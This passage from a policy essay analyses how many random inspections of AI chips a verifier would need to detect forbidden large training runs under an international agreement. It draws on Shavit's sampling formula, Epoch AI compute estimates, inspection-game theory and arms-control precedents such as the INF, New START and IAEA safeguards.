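Shavit applied the formula to the H100, then a new chip. For a prover with 100,000 H100s, catching a run of about 10<sup>25</sup> operations with 90% probability would take 771 inspections a year, or about 63 a month, if the run were spread over a year. If the prover finished the run in 30 days, the number would be 758.

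Smaller runs were much harder to catch. Catching a run the size of GPT-3's, about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, required 24,300 inspections a year, almost a quarter of the stock, compared with only 60 for a run of 1.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

Shavit also imagined a world a few years later with ten million AI chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Catching a run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations there would take about 232,000 inspections a year. If one inspector could check 1,000 chips a year, 232 inspectors would be enough, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

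The faster chips account for much of that number. With the same number of ordinary H100s, Shavit's figure is about 77,000 inspections. If each chip is three times as fast, the prover can use a third as many, so each random draw is a third as likely to pick one of them.

### Stocks and runs in 2026

The real world probably already has as much AI computing power as the imagined one, whose ten million chips would equal 30 million H100s. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, of which 12 to 16 million were operating. The total sold had tripled in a year, and in May 2026 Epoch AI expected similar growth to continue. If it does, the total will reach about 60 million by the end of 2026.

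Training runs have grown too. The largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, according to Epoch AI. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) uses the same figure in its question about whether anyone will reach 10<sup>27</sup> by June 2027. Developers have revealed little about the training of closed models since early 2025, so there may already be larger runs.

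The table applies Shavit's formula to these figures, with the same *p*, *f*, *T* and *T*<sub>m</sub> as in the example. The first stock is the computing capacity OpenAI used at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts at 1.74 million H100-equivalents. Each entry gives the number of inspections needed per month, followed by the number of inspectors required if each checks 1,000 chips a year.

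| Size of run, *H* | OpenAI, end of 2025 (1.74 million) | World, end of 2025 (20 million) | World, end of 2026 if the stock triples (60 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>24</sup> | 10,900 (134) | 126,000 (1,530) | 377,000 (4,590) |
| 10<sup>25</sup> | 1,090 (14) | 12,600 (153) | 37,700 (459) |
| 10<sup>26</sup> | 108 (2) | 1,260 (16) | 3,770 (46) |
| 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 21 (1) | 250 (4) | 753 (10) |

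For runs the size of Grok 4's, the sixth premise holds easily, since ten inspectors could cover the whole world. At 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the verifier would need an inspectorate larger than the nuclear one. At 10<sup>24</sup>, the limit in the draft superintelligence treaty, it would need thousands of inspectors, and the premise fails unless the verifier can concentrate on a few owners.

The entries are rough. Most estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* have ranges that span about a factor of two, and the estimates include retired chips. Shavit's value for *a* is the H100's speed with 16-bit numbers, but major developers now also train with 8-bit numbers, which usually doubles the speed. A prover who did so would need half as many chips, so every entry would double. But the formula also assumes that chips run at full speed throughout, which real training runs never achieve, so a real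 run needs more chips and is easier to find.

### Fast chips and slow chips

An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing power, but an inspector examines physical chips, and the number of chips can differ a lot from the number of H100-equivalents. In Epoch AI's production data, one of Google's older TPU v5e chips counts as about 0.2 of an H100. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the 800,000 TPUs that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 had the computing power of 2 million H100s, or 2.5 each.

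Suppose an owner has 50,000 old chips and 50,000 new ones, and needs the power of 2,500 H100s for a forbidden run. It could use 12,500 old chips or 1,000 new ones. If the verifier is equally likely to select any chip, the owner should use the new ones, because the run would then involve only 1% of the stock. The verifier would need 230 draws for a 90% chance of catching the run, even if every chip involved held evidence.

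The verifier can remove this advantage by making each chip's chance of selection proportional to its speed. The owner's total computing power is 135,000 H100-equivalents, and the forbidden run uses 1.85% of it whichever chips do the work, so the verifier needs only 124 draws. With this weighting, *C* in the formula can be the number of H100-equivalents, as in the table above.

### Stretching or rushing the run

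A prover might try to avoid detection by using fewer chips for longer. In the original example, it could spread the 10<sup>26</sup> operations over a year and use 3,171 chips instead of 38,580. Each draw would be much less likely to hit one of those chips, but the verifier would make twelve times as many draws before the run ended. With 627 inspections a month, the chance of catching the prover would drop only slightly from 90.0%.

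Shavit tested this more generally. If the run takes *k* times as long on 1/*k* as many chips, and every chip in it has a snapshot, the chance of detection is

1 − (1 − *b* ÷ *k*)<sup>*ks*</sup>

where *b* is the share of the stock that the original run would have used. Even a run 100 times longer reduced the chance of detection by less than 5%. The prover would gain almost nothing in secrecy and would get its model much later.

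A prover who shortens the run, hoping to finish before most chips have saved a snapshot, ends up with more chips holding evidence. To complete 10<sup>26</sup> operations in three days, the prover would need about 386,000 H100s, each with a 26% chance of having a snapshot. About 100,000 chips would then hold evidence, compared with about 36,700 after a 30-day run. Shavit proves that shortening the run always has this effect. The total chip-time stays the same, and so does the expected number of snapshots, but they are spread across more chips.

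### When the inspector misses the evidence

If inspectors miss half of the incriminating chips they examine, the monthly sample in the example doubles from 627 to about 1,255.

But that is true only if the misses are independent. A prover that has found a way to alter chips without leaving a trace can use it on all of them, and every inspection will fail for the same reason. Suppose the verifier thinks there is a 50% chance that the prover has such a method. Then 627 inspections give only a 45% chance of catching the run, and inspecting every chip in the world would not raise it above 50%. In that case, the verifier should spend its money on improving inspections instead of doing more of them.

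A single suspicious chip may also not justify an accusation, since a damaged seal, for instance, could result from careless maintenance. If the verifier wants at least two incriminating chips before it accuses anyone, the sample in the example has to grow to about 1,060.

### Many owners

The calculation works only if *C* includes every chip that could have contributed to the run. Suppose 20 companies have 500,000 chips each, and their government makes them contribute equally to one secret run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A verifier that audits one company, and assumes any forbidden run would be entirely on that company's chips, would inspect 31 chips. It would have an 11% chance of catching the run, because that company supplied only a twentieth of the chips used.

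Shavit proposes treating all the companies as one large prover. Inspecting 31 chips at each of the 20 companies would bring the chance back to about 90%, however they had divided the work. This would require a much larger total sample, which Shavit thought would probably be affordable only for the largest runs.

Concentrated ownership makes sampling easier. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, so most of the sampled chips would belong to these five companies. Sampling by owner also avoids the need for rental records. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the computing capacity they use, so auditing OpenAI on its own would also require rental records from several cloud companies.

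Having the same chance of detecting a violation in two states could require very different numbers of inspections. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72% of AI computing capacity sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. If a stock of 20 million H100-equivalents were split in those proportions, the verifier would need about 900 inspections a month in the United States and 125 in China to have the same chance of catching a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. American negotiators might find that difference hard to defend at home, although it follows directly from the United States having more chips.

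A country can also use chips outside its borders. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to about an eighth of the world's computing capacity, including chips that its companies use remotely through cloud services. Inspectors who sampled only chips in China could miss a run that a Chinese company carried out on rented chips in Malaysia.

### A threshold that ages

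For a fixed *H*, the necessary sample grows at the same rate as the world's computing power, which has risen about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI's production data. A limit that 16 inspectors could enforce at the end of 2025 would require about 46 a year later, even without any new inventions.

The largest training runs have grown faster than the stock of chips. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If the limit rose at the same rate, the required sample would shrink by about a third each year. This supports Shavit's expectation that runs near the frontier will remain detectable with few samples, but an agreement with such a limit would also permit larger runs each year.

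Better algorithms make verification harder because they let a developer reach the same ability with fewer operations. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any other model, yet assessments did not find it much better than smaller ones such as GPT-5. An agreement about dangerous abilities therefore could not rely on catching only the largest runs. If the operations needed for a given ability halved each year while the stock of computing power tripled, the required sample would grow sixfold each year. A verifier that needed 1,255 inspections a month at the start would need about 45,000 a month two years later.

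Harack and colleagues design their proposals to work even if algorithms progress rapidly, which is a good reason for them not to rely on random inspection alone.

Limits on post-training are even harder to enforce with random inspections. It would take 39 H100s 30 days to reach the draft superintelligence treaty's limit of 10<sup>23</sup> operations. To catch such a run in a stock of only 100,000 chips, the verifier would have to make about 6,280 inspections a month, which adds up to three-quarters of the stock every year.

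### Exempt chips

A random sample cannot detect a run on chips that the agreement exempts. Suppose it exempts 1% of a world stock of 20 million H100-equivalents, so that universities and small companies do not have to keep logs. Those 200,000 chips could complete 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about six days if one organisation used them all together. To keep such a run from finishing within a year, the exemption would have to cover no more than about 3,170 H100-equivalents, or 0.016% of the stock.

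Shavit accepts that the system can't reliably detect runs small enough to be done entirely on unmonitored chips, whether those chips are exempt, too old or undeclared. Such runs can still be very large. In a year, 100,000 unmonitored H100s could perform 3 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations, six times as many as the largest known run used.

An exemption for small sites has the same weakness. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that several groups of perhaps 5,000 chips could carry out a large training run together over long-distance connections. Eight such groups would be enough for the 30-day run in the example. The paper also expects cheats to prefer this arrangement, because an agreement that forbids large runs gives them a reason to avoid large, conspicuous data centres. Harack and colleagues assume that training across many sites will become possible with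 little loss of efficiency, and conclude that verification has to cover small data centres too.

### Drawing sites instead of chips

So far, the verifier has drawn individual chips from the whole register. An inspectorate with a limited travel budget would probably prefer to pick a few data centres and examine many chips at each. This saves a lot of travel, but it can ruin the sample.

Return to the company with 100,000 chips, and suppose that it has 50 sites with 2,000 chips each. All 1,300 incriminating chips are at one of them. If inspectors draw 176 chips from the whole register, they have a 90% chance of catching the violation. If they instead pick five sites at random and examine 35 chips at each, they look at almost the same number of chips, but their chance is only

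5 ÷ 50 = 10%

Examining all 2,000 chips at each of the five sites would not help, because in nine cases out of ten the violation is at one of the other 45 sites. Inspectors would have to visit 45 sites to have a 90% chance of finding it.

The efficient plan is to inspect a few chips at each of many sites. At the guilty site, 65% of the chips are incriminating, so three random draws there would find at least one 96% of the time. Inspecting three chips at each of the 50 sites would therefore give the verifier a better chance than the 176 random draws, with only 150 inspections, though the verifier would still have to reach every site.

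Site visits are more likely to catch a violation that is spread over more sites. If the company divided the 1,300 chips equally among ten sites, five visits with 35 inspections each would catch it about 65% of the time. A prover that knows inspectors will visit only a few sites should therefore concentrate its cheating at one site.

A large training run can take up a small fraction of a modern data centre. Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest site in Epoch AI's data centre database, has the computing capacity of 1,475,000 H100s. A 30-day run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would occupy 2.6% of it. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expects one Microsoft site to be able to do more than 225 GPT-4-sized runs each month by the end of 2027.

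Larger sites also make the search inside a building harder. Epoch AI reports that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024. In September 2024 the largest site was Colossus 1, with 100,000 H100-equivalents. The same forbidden run would have used 39% of that capacity, and checking six random chips would have been enough to catch it 90% of the time. At Colossus 2, inspectors would need to check 92 chips for the same chance of catching it.

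#### How many trips the sample would take

The biggest sites are few enough to visit regularly. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that in September 2026 its database covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing capacity. The other 56% is spread over an unknown number of sites. If their average capacity were a tenth of the average in the database, there would be about 1,100 of them.

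Under that assumption, the monthly sample of 1,255 chips for the world at the end of 2025 would come from about 600 sites, most of them small, with only one or two selected chips each. An inspector who made two trips a week for 50 weeks could visit 100 sites a year, so the verifier would need about 73 inspectors, compared with the 16 in the table.

Shavit's figure of 1,000 chips per inspector therefore depends on chips being brought to a central place, as Shavit suggests. If the prover ships each selected chip to a neutral site, the verifier can sample the whole register without visiting every building. But a shipped chip gives inspectors less evidence than a visit does. A reasonable compromise might be to keep inspectors permanently at the largest data centres and have small ones ship most of their selected chips, with occasional visits to check the buildings.

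### When one chip is enough

Some violations involve very few chips. One altered chip may be enough to steal data from a whole group, and a forbidden model may run on a single server of eight chips. The next table shows how many of 100,000 chips the verifier would have to inspect, without examining any chip twice, to have a 90% chance of finding at least one incriminating chip.

| Incriminating chips | Inspections needed | Share of the stock |
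|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90,000 | 90% |
| 8 | 25,000 | 25% |
| 100 | 2,280 | 2.3% |
| 1,300 | 176 | 0.18% |

The forbidden model could be even harder to find. Shavit points out that someone with a copy of the weights may be able to run it on consumer graphics cards, which no register of AI chips would list.

Sampling gives the verifier almost no protection against a single altered chip. The verifier would have to check every chip when the prover installs it and rely on seals and sensors afterwards, or require a design in which no chip can access the others' secrets. Both are practical for a small, heavily guarded facility such as Harack and colleagues' neutral data centre. With millions of chips, the verifier would probably have to accept that some small violations will go unnoticed.

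## Random timing, notice and deterrence

Even with a 90% chance of finding a large violation, a verifier would much rather that nobody committed one. The seventh premise is that a prover who expects the verifier to catch a violation will comply. Whether this holds depends on how much evidence is left when an inspector arrives and on what the prover stands to gain and lose.

### Choosing the chips and choosing the day

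Random inspection can keep the prover from knowing which chips the verifier will examine, when it will examine them, or both. The sample sizes in the previous section rely only on the random choice of chips.

If every chip kept a log that the prover could not erase, the verifier could announce a year ahead that it would inspect on the first Monday of every month, as long as it waited until that morning to randomly choose which serial numbers to check. Knowing the date would not help a prover who had used 1,300 chips for a forbidden run, because the logs would still show it. A seal that nobody can repair would likewise preserve evidence of tampering until the inspection.

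An inspector sees only where a chip is during the visit. If a company has lent 1,300 chips to a customer in a forbidden country, a week's notice is enough to fly them home, show them to the inspector and send them back. Cabling violations can be hidden even faster, since a technician can unplug a forbidden cable in a minute. To catch either kind of violation, the inspector has to arrive before the prover can hide it.

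| Evidence | How long it lasts | What the prover must not predict | Longest safe notice (rough) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash in a chip's protected log | Until the log fills up or somebody defeats its protection | Which chip | Weeks |
| Broken seal | Until somebody makes a convincing replacement | Which chip | Days |
| Chip missing from its address | Until the chip comes back | Which chip and when | Less than the journey home |
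| Forbidden cable or transmitter | Until somebody removes it | When | Minutes |

Sensors can make the timing of an inspection less important because they record temporary changes. With a camera above the cable trays, or a daily ping to each chip, an inspector can discover on Monday that there was an extra cable on Saturday.

Naming a chip for inspection also warns the prover, who might wreck it and report a fault. Suppose 2% of chips fail in a normal year and the prover has two days to deliver a sample of 176. An honest prover would have a chip fail between selection and inspection in only about one sample in fifty. Such a failure is suspicious enough that the verifier should at least draw more chips from the same building.

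Neither side should control the draw. Each could choose a secret random number and give the other its hash. Both would then reveal their numbers, check them against the hashes, and use the sum to pick the serial numbers. A side that disliked the likely result could still refuse to reveal its number, so the agreement should treat that as refusing the inspection.

### Periodic, random and challenge inspections

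A periodic inspection takes place on a date that both sides know in advance. This makes it easy to plan, and it is good enough for reading protected logs or servicing sensors, but it also lets the prover prepare. If a company keeps chips abroad for 51 weeks a year and brings them home for the audit, the audit finds nothing wrong. A single visit in a random week, without enough notice for the company to return the chips, has a 98% chance of finding them gone.

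A challenge inspection is the only one of the three that can cover a building missing from the register. But the verifier needs a lead, and acting on it may reveal how much the verifier knows. A random inspection needs no lead and implies no accusation, which probably makes it easier for the host to accept.

The difference matters for the Chip Security Act, which Congress is considering as part of the annual defence bill. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), written by a blogger with no legal background, points out that the version a House committee passed in March lists "periodic" on-site audits as one option, and that "periodic" audits don't have to be a surprise. Rehman argues that inspections must be random or at very short notice, because the company could otherwise move incriminating objects before the auditors arrive.

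This criticism is fair, since the audits are meant to establish where chips are. But even a predictable audit would catch some smugglers, because a reseller that has sold its chips for good can't easily borrow them back. It might show the auditors replicas, though. The word "periodic" also allows for unannounced audits, which the Commerce Department could require in its rules.

### The covert adversary

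All of this assumes a prover who wants to avoid getting caught. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2009) introduced the term "covert adversary" for this kind of opponent. Cryptographers had mostly planned for opponents who follow the procedure while trying to learn secrets from it, or for opponents who will do anything at all. A covert adversary is somewhere in between, because it will cheat in any way it can but does not want to be caught.

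Aumann and Lindell thought this described much of business, politics and diplomacy, where exposure brings embarrassment and a loss of reputation. Defences against such an opponent can be much more efficient, because they only have to expose each attempt at cheating with at least a certain probability, rather than prevent all cheating. Aumann and Lindell call this minimum probability the deterrence factor.

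Shavit applies this model to the owners of AI chips. It suits random inspection well, because finding one chip with evidence of a violation would do little to deter an owner who didn't care about exposure. A covert adversary does care, but it may still cheat if it judges the benefit to be worth the risk.

### When cheating stops paying

Let *G* be what the prover gains if it cheats and nobody finds out, *L* what it loses if the verifier catches it, and *p* the chance that this happens. Both amounts are relative to complying, which counts as zero. On average, cheating brings

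(1 − *p*) × *G* − *p* × *L*

This is negative, so cheating does not pay, when

*p* > *G* ÷ (*G* + *L*)

Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derives the same condition for arms control treaties. The table shows what that condition means for the earlier example, a 30-day run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations hidden among ten million H100s.

| Loss if caught | Chance of detection must exceed | Chips to inspect each month |
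|---|---|---|
| One-ninth of the gain | 90% | 627 |
| Equal to the gain | 50% | 189 |
| Four times the gain | 20% | 61 |
| Nine times the gain | 10% | 29 |

If the penalty is heavy, deterrence therefore needs far fewer inspections than near-certain detection does. Small chances also add up. A 10% chance of detection each month becomes

1 − 0.9<sup>12</sup> = 72%

over a year, provided that each month's draw is independent and the evidence lasts. If the evidence disappears after two months, the chance reaches only 19%, which is just too low to deter a prover whose loss would be four times its gain.

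Nobody can measure *G* and *L* for a secret AI project, so the condition is more useful for showing which factors matter than for setting an exact sample size. Deterrence also depends on the prover's own estimate of *p*, so a state that wrongly believes it can fool the inspectors will cheat even if the real odds are against it.

### Why both sides randomise

The condition treats the chance of detection as fixed, but a verifier can change how often it inspects. If it always inspects, the prover complies, and the inspections start to look like a waste of money. If it then stops, the prover cheats and inspections become worthwhile again, so no fixed pair of choices is stable. In the models known as inspection games, both sides usually end up randomising, with the verifier choosing a probability of inspecting and the prover a probability of cheating.

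Avenhaus illustrates this with ticket checks on public transport in Munich. Suppose a ticket costs 3 euros, the fine is 60 euros and checking one passenger costs 1.50 euros. The inspectors should check 5% of passengers, because fare dodgers then pay an average of 3 euros per trip in fines, the same as the fare. In equilibrium, 2.5% of passengers travel without a ticket, and their fines exactly cover the cost of the checks.

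The actual fare and fine in Munich roughly fitted the model, but the city treasurer complained that the fines covered only about half the cost of the inspectors. Avenhaus suggests that habitual fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors before they could check anyone. Chip inspectors could also give themselves away by booking flights or applying for visas.

Treaties usually limit the number of inspections. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyses games in which an inspector has to spread a fixed number of visits over a larger number of periods, and the other party can count the visits. A visit detects a violation only if both happen in the same period, as when the violation is a cable that the prover removes afterwards. In the simplest version, where getting caught ends the game but brings no further penalty, an inspector with two visits left for twelve months should visit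 in the first month with a probability of one in six (2 ÷ 12). The inspector needs to know only how many visits and periods remain, not whether the other party has already cheated.

The inspector does better by announcing the probability of inspection in advance and letting a random device, such as a roulette wheel, decide when to inspect. A caught violation then hurts both sides, and in von Stengel's model the inspected party complies as long as inspections remain. After the last inspection, the inspected party cheats in every remaining period that offers a reward for cheating.

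An annual quota is therefore risky for facts that leave no record. If a treaty allowed 18 inspections a year and the verifier used the last one in October, the prover could rearrange its cables freely in November and December. Holding a random draw every month, with the same probability of inspection each time, would be safer, although the number of visits would then vary from year to year. Von Stengel mentions an overall frequency of this kind, with a public randomising device, as a possible extension of the model.

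The agreement should also oblige the verifier to carry out every inspection that the random draw selects. When the prover is complying, each visit costs money and finds no violations, so the verifier will be tempted to skip some.

Random timing matters much less when violations leave traces. In another model that Avenhaus describes, the inspector visits once during the year and can find earlier violations. A thorough inspection at the end of the year finds everything. The prover gains more the longer a violation goes undetected. If inspections are error-free and the prover can see the visit happen, the inspector does best by visiting halfway through the year. The prover complies if the penalty is more than half of what a full year of cheating would bring.

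If the prover can't tell when the visit takes place, the inspector should choose the date at random, and a penalty of about 37% is enough. The prover would almost certainly notice an inspector arriving in person, but a verifier could check stored hashes or sensor readings without saying which ones or when.

### What earlier inspectors were allowed to do

Missile inspectors worked with short notice instead of complete surprise. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Federation of American Scientists' *INF Short-Notice Inspections* describes how a visit worked:

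1. A team of ten inspectors landed at an agreed point of entry, such as Moscow.
2. The team's leader named the site. The hosts had not known which one it would be.
3. The hosts had nine hours to get the team there. The most distant Soviet site was nearly 1,200 kilometres from Moscow, so both countries kept aircraft ready.
4. The inspectors had 24 hours to check the declared items. They carried scales, measuring tapes, a rod and a camera.

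Each side could make 20 such visits a year at first, then 15, and finally 10, for a total of 185 over 13 years. There were 72 missile bases and support sites in the western Soviet Union. If the United States had spread its visits evenly over them, each site would have had about a 28% chance of a visit in an early year and 14% in a late one. If a violation took place at one site and inspectors who went there were sure to recognise it, the early rate would deter a state that stood to lose four times as much by being caught as it would gain by cheating. The late rate would deter that state only if the evidence lasted into a second year.

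The INF Treaty achieved its immediate aim of eliminating an entire class of missiles, according to an American official quoted in Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2012). But its nine-hour notice period would be too long for data centres. Nine hours is little time to hide a missile and its launcher, but plenty to drive a server to another building or remove a cable. Inspectors permanently stationed at the largest data centres could reach a selected rack in minutes.

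Under the New START treaty between the United States and Russia, which entered into force in 2011, inspectors could arrive at a base on short notice, choose one missile and count its warheads, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START Fact Sheet* (2017). Each side could make ten visits a year to bases with deployed weapons and eight to other sites. The earlier START I treaty had allowed 28 visits, but these had to cover 70 sites, compared with 35 Russian sites under New START, according to the center.

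New START also tracked individual missiles and bombers, much like a chip register would track chips. Each had a unique identifier, and Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before certain new missiles left the factory, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New START* reported that in the first year, both sides used all 18 inspections and exchanged 1,800 notifications. Inspections stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic, Russia refused to resume them in 2022, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

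The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) works on a larger scale, carrying out more than 3,000 inspections at over 1,300 facilities in 2024. Its standard agreements let it make some routine inspections without notice, on the principle of random sampling. Under the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that 144 countries had in force at the end of 2025, inspectors can sometimes demand access with only two hours' notice.

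That year the IAEA reached conclusions about 175 of the 190 states where it applied safeguards. The other 15 had an old form of agreement for states with little or no nuclear material, which the IAEA says is too limited to support credible conclusions.

These precedents show that rivals can accept inspectors at short notice. They are weaker evidence of deterrence, because nobody knows how many of the states would have cheated without inspections. *Inspector Leadership*, a chapter on the mathematics of inspections, observes that inspected parties behave legally in the vast majority of cases.

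### A prize larger than any penalty

Deterrence is weakest when a state thinks that secretly building a powerful AI system would give it a decisive lead over its rivals. If the gain from cheating is 100 times the loss from being caught, the chance of detection has to exceed 99% to deter it. For a large run, that takes only about twice as many inspections as a 90% chance. But a larger sample does not help against tampering that inspectors cannot detect. If there is a 10% chance that the prover can tamper undetectably, the chance of detection is at most 90%, and the prover will cheat if its gain is more than nine times its loss.

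Cheating may gain a state less than it seems to, because a secret run might fail, and a lead might not last once rivals found out and resumed their own work. Some states might also cheat mainly because they fear that others are cheating. Harack and colleagues compare this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties fail to cooperate although both would be better off if they did. Reliable inspections reduce that fear, so these states have less reason to cheat.

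None of this would restrain a government convinced that a single run will bring it lasting dominance. The seventh premise probably fails for such a government. It is much more plausible for companies and for states that see a forbidden run as useful but not decisive.

### Catching the run too late

An inspector may find a violation only after the violator has benefited from it. *Timely inspection and deterrence* defines "critical time" as the longest delay in detection that still lets an agreement meet its objectives. For a limit on training, that time may run out when the prover has a finished model and can copy the weights.

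A prover may keep its whole gain even when caught, which Aumann and Lindell compare to letting bank robbers keep the stolen money after their arrest. The condition for deterrence then becomes *p* > *G* ÷ *L*. With a loss four times the gain, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating rises only from 20% to 25%. If the loss equals the gain, even certain detection leaves the prover no worse off than if it had complied.

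The verifier can find some violations earlier by spreading its inspections over the month. In the example, it could inspect about 21 chips a day instead of 627 at the end. Its chance of catching the prover would then be about 44% halfway through the illegal part of the run and 81% by the end. The remaining risk is another reason to set the legal limit below the level the parties fear.

### Penalties that nobody enforces

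The loss *L* depends on what other states do after a violation. Russia broke the INF Treaty with a new missile long after inspections ended in 2001. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, the United States announced diplomatic, military and economic measures in December 2017 and gave formal notice of withdrawal in February 2019. Withdrawal was an odd punishment because it also freed Russia from the limits it had broken.

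If a prover thinks there is only a one-in-four chance that anyone will impose a penalty worth four times its gain, the penalty it expects if caught equals the gain. The verifier then needs a 50% chance of detection to deter it, instead of 20%, even if discovery always forces the prover to abandon the project.

Evidence that other countries can check for themselves would make enforcement more likely. The cryptography paper *Calling Out Cheaters* proposes protocols that give anyone who detects cheating a certificate they can publish and nobody can forge to frame an innocent party. It argues that fear of public humiliation or legal consequences would make even a small chance of detection enough to deter cheating. A hash signed by a chip could serve a similar purpose. However, it would show only that the prover could not explain what the chip had recorded, and the prover might accuse the manufacturer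 of forging it.

### False alarms

Inspecting a large sample every month will eventually produce false alarms, even if inspectors rarely make mistakes. If one inspection in 1,000 wrongly suggests tampering, an honest prover with 627 chips inspected each month has a 47% chance of at least one false alarm in any given month.

False alarms also weaken deterrence, because they make compliance less attractive. If an honest prover faces a false alarm with probability *α* and each one costs it *F*, Avenhaus's condition becomes

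*p* > (*G* + *αF*) ÷ (*G* + *L*)

With *α* at 47%, *F* equal to *G* and *L* equal to 4*G*, the necessary chance of detection rises from 20% to 29%.

The remedy is to inspect the site again after an alarm. If 65% of the chips there are incriminating, as at the guilty site in the previous section, inspectors who return and examine three more chips have a 96% chance of finding at least one more incriminating chip. At an innocent site, the chance of a second false alarm is 0.3%. That figure assumes that mistakes are independent, but a bad batch of seals could cause false alarms on many chips at one site, so engineers from both sides would have to examine the fault before anyone made an accusation.

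The INF Treaty's inspection protocol, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, let inspectors ask their hosts to explain anything ambiguous. If the explanation did not settle a question about an object or building, the hosts photographed it, and the inspection report included the question, the explanations and the photographs. This left the two governments to decide what to do next, away from the site.

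### Refusal and delay

A guilty prover's simplest defence is to keep the inspectors out. Shavit would count this as a sign of guilt, and a rough calculation supports the idea. Suppose 5% of provers are cheating, and that a cheat refuses an inspection 60% of the time and an honest prover 2% of the time. A prover who refuses is then guilty with a probability of

(0.05 × 0.6) ÷ (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.02) = 61%

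Repeated refusals justify further action, but they do not prove a violation. An honest state may refuse each time to protect military secrets at the site. The agreement could let the state offer an alternative by a fixed deadline, such as shipping the chip to a neutral site. If it offered nothing, the refusal would count as a failed inspection.

Delay is harder to judge. After the military attacks on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran and the IAEA signed an agreement on inspection procedures in September (IAEA, 2026). In November, the IAEA (2025) reported that Iran was allowing inspections, with advance notice, at almost all of the unaffected facilities. The agency had not yet verified anything at the damaged ones or received a report that Iran owed it "without delay".

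The agency had also insisted that Iran could not suspend its obligations under any circumstances, and had reminded it how quickly inspectors are supposed to detect a diversion of nuclear material (IAEA, 2026). Iran could point to real damage and security concerns, but whatever its motives, inspectors went months without knowing what had happened to the material. With AI chips, a one-month delay could be long enough to finish a forbidden run.

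### Dividing inspections between alarms and chance

Most visits can follow up on remote alarms, such as missed pings, signs of training at a site that has declared only inference, or missing data behind a recorded hash. The rest should stay random, so that inspectors also visit provers who set off no alarms.

The random share of inspections has to be large enough to deter on its own. If the loss is four times the gain, the verifier in the example could reserve slightly more than 61 of its 627 monthly inspections for the random draw and use the rest to respond to alarms.

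A prover who takes part in the draw can tell which inspected chips the draw did not select. It could infer that something about those chips had attracted the verifier's attention, and learn over time what does so. The verifier can make this harder by also inspecting some chips that it picks arbitrarily outside the draw.
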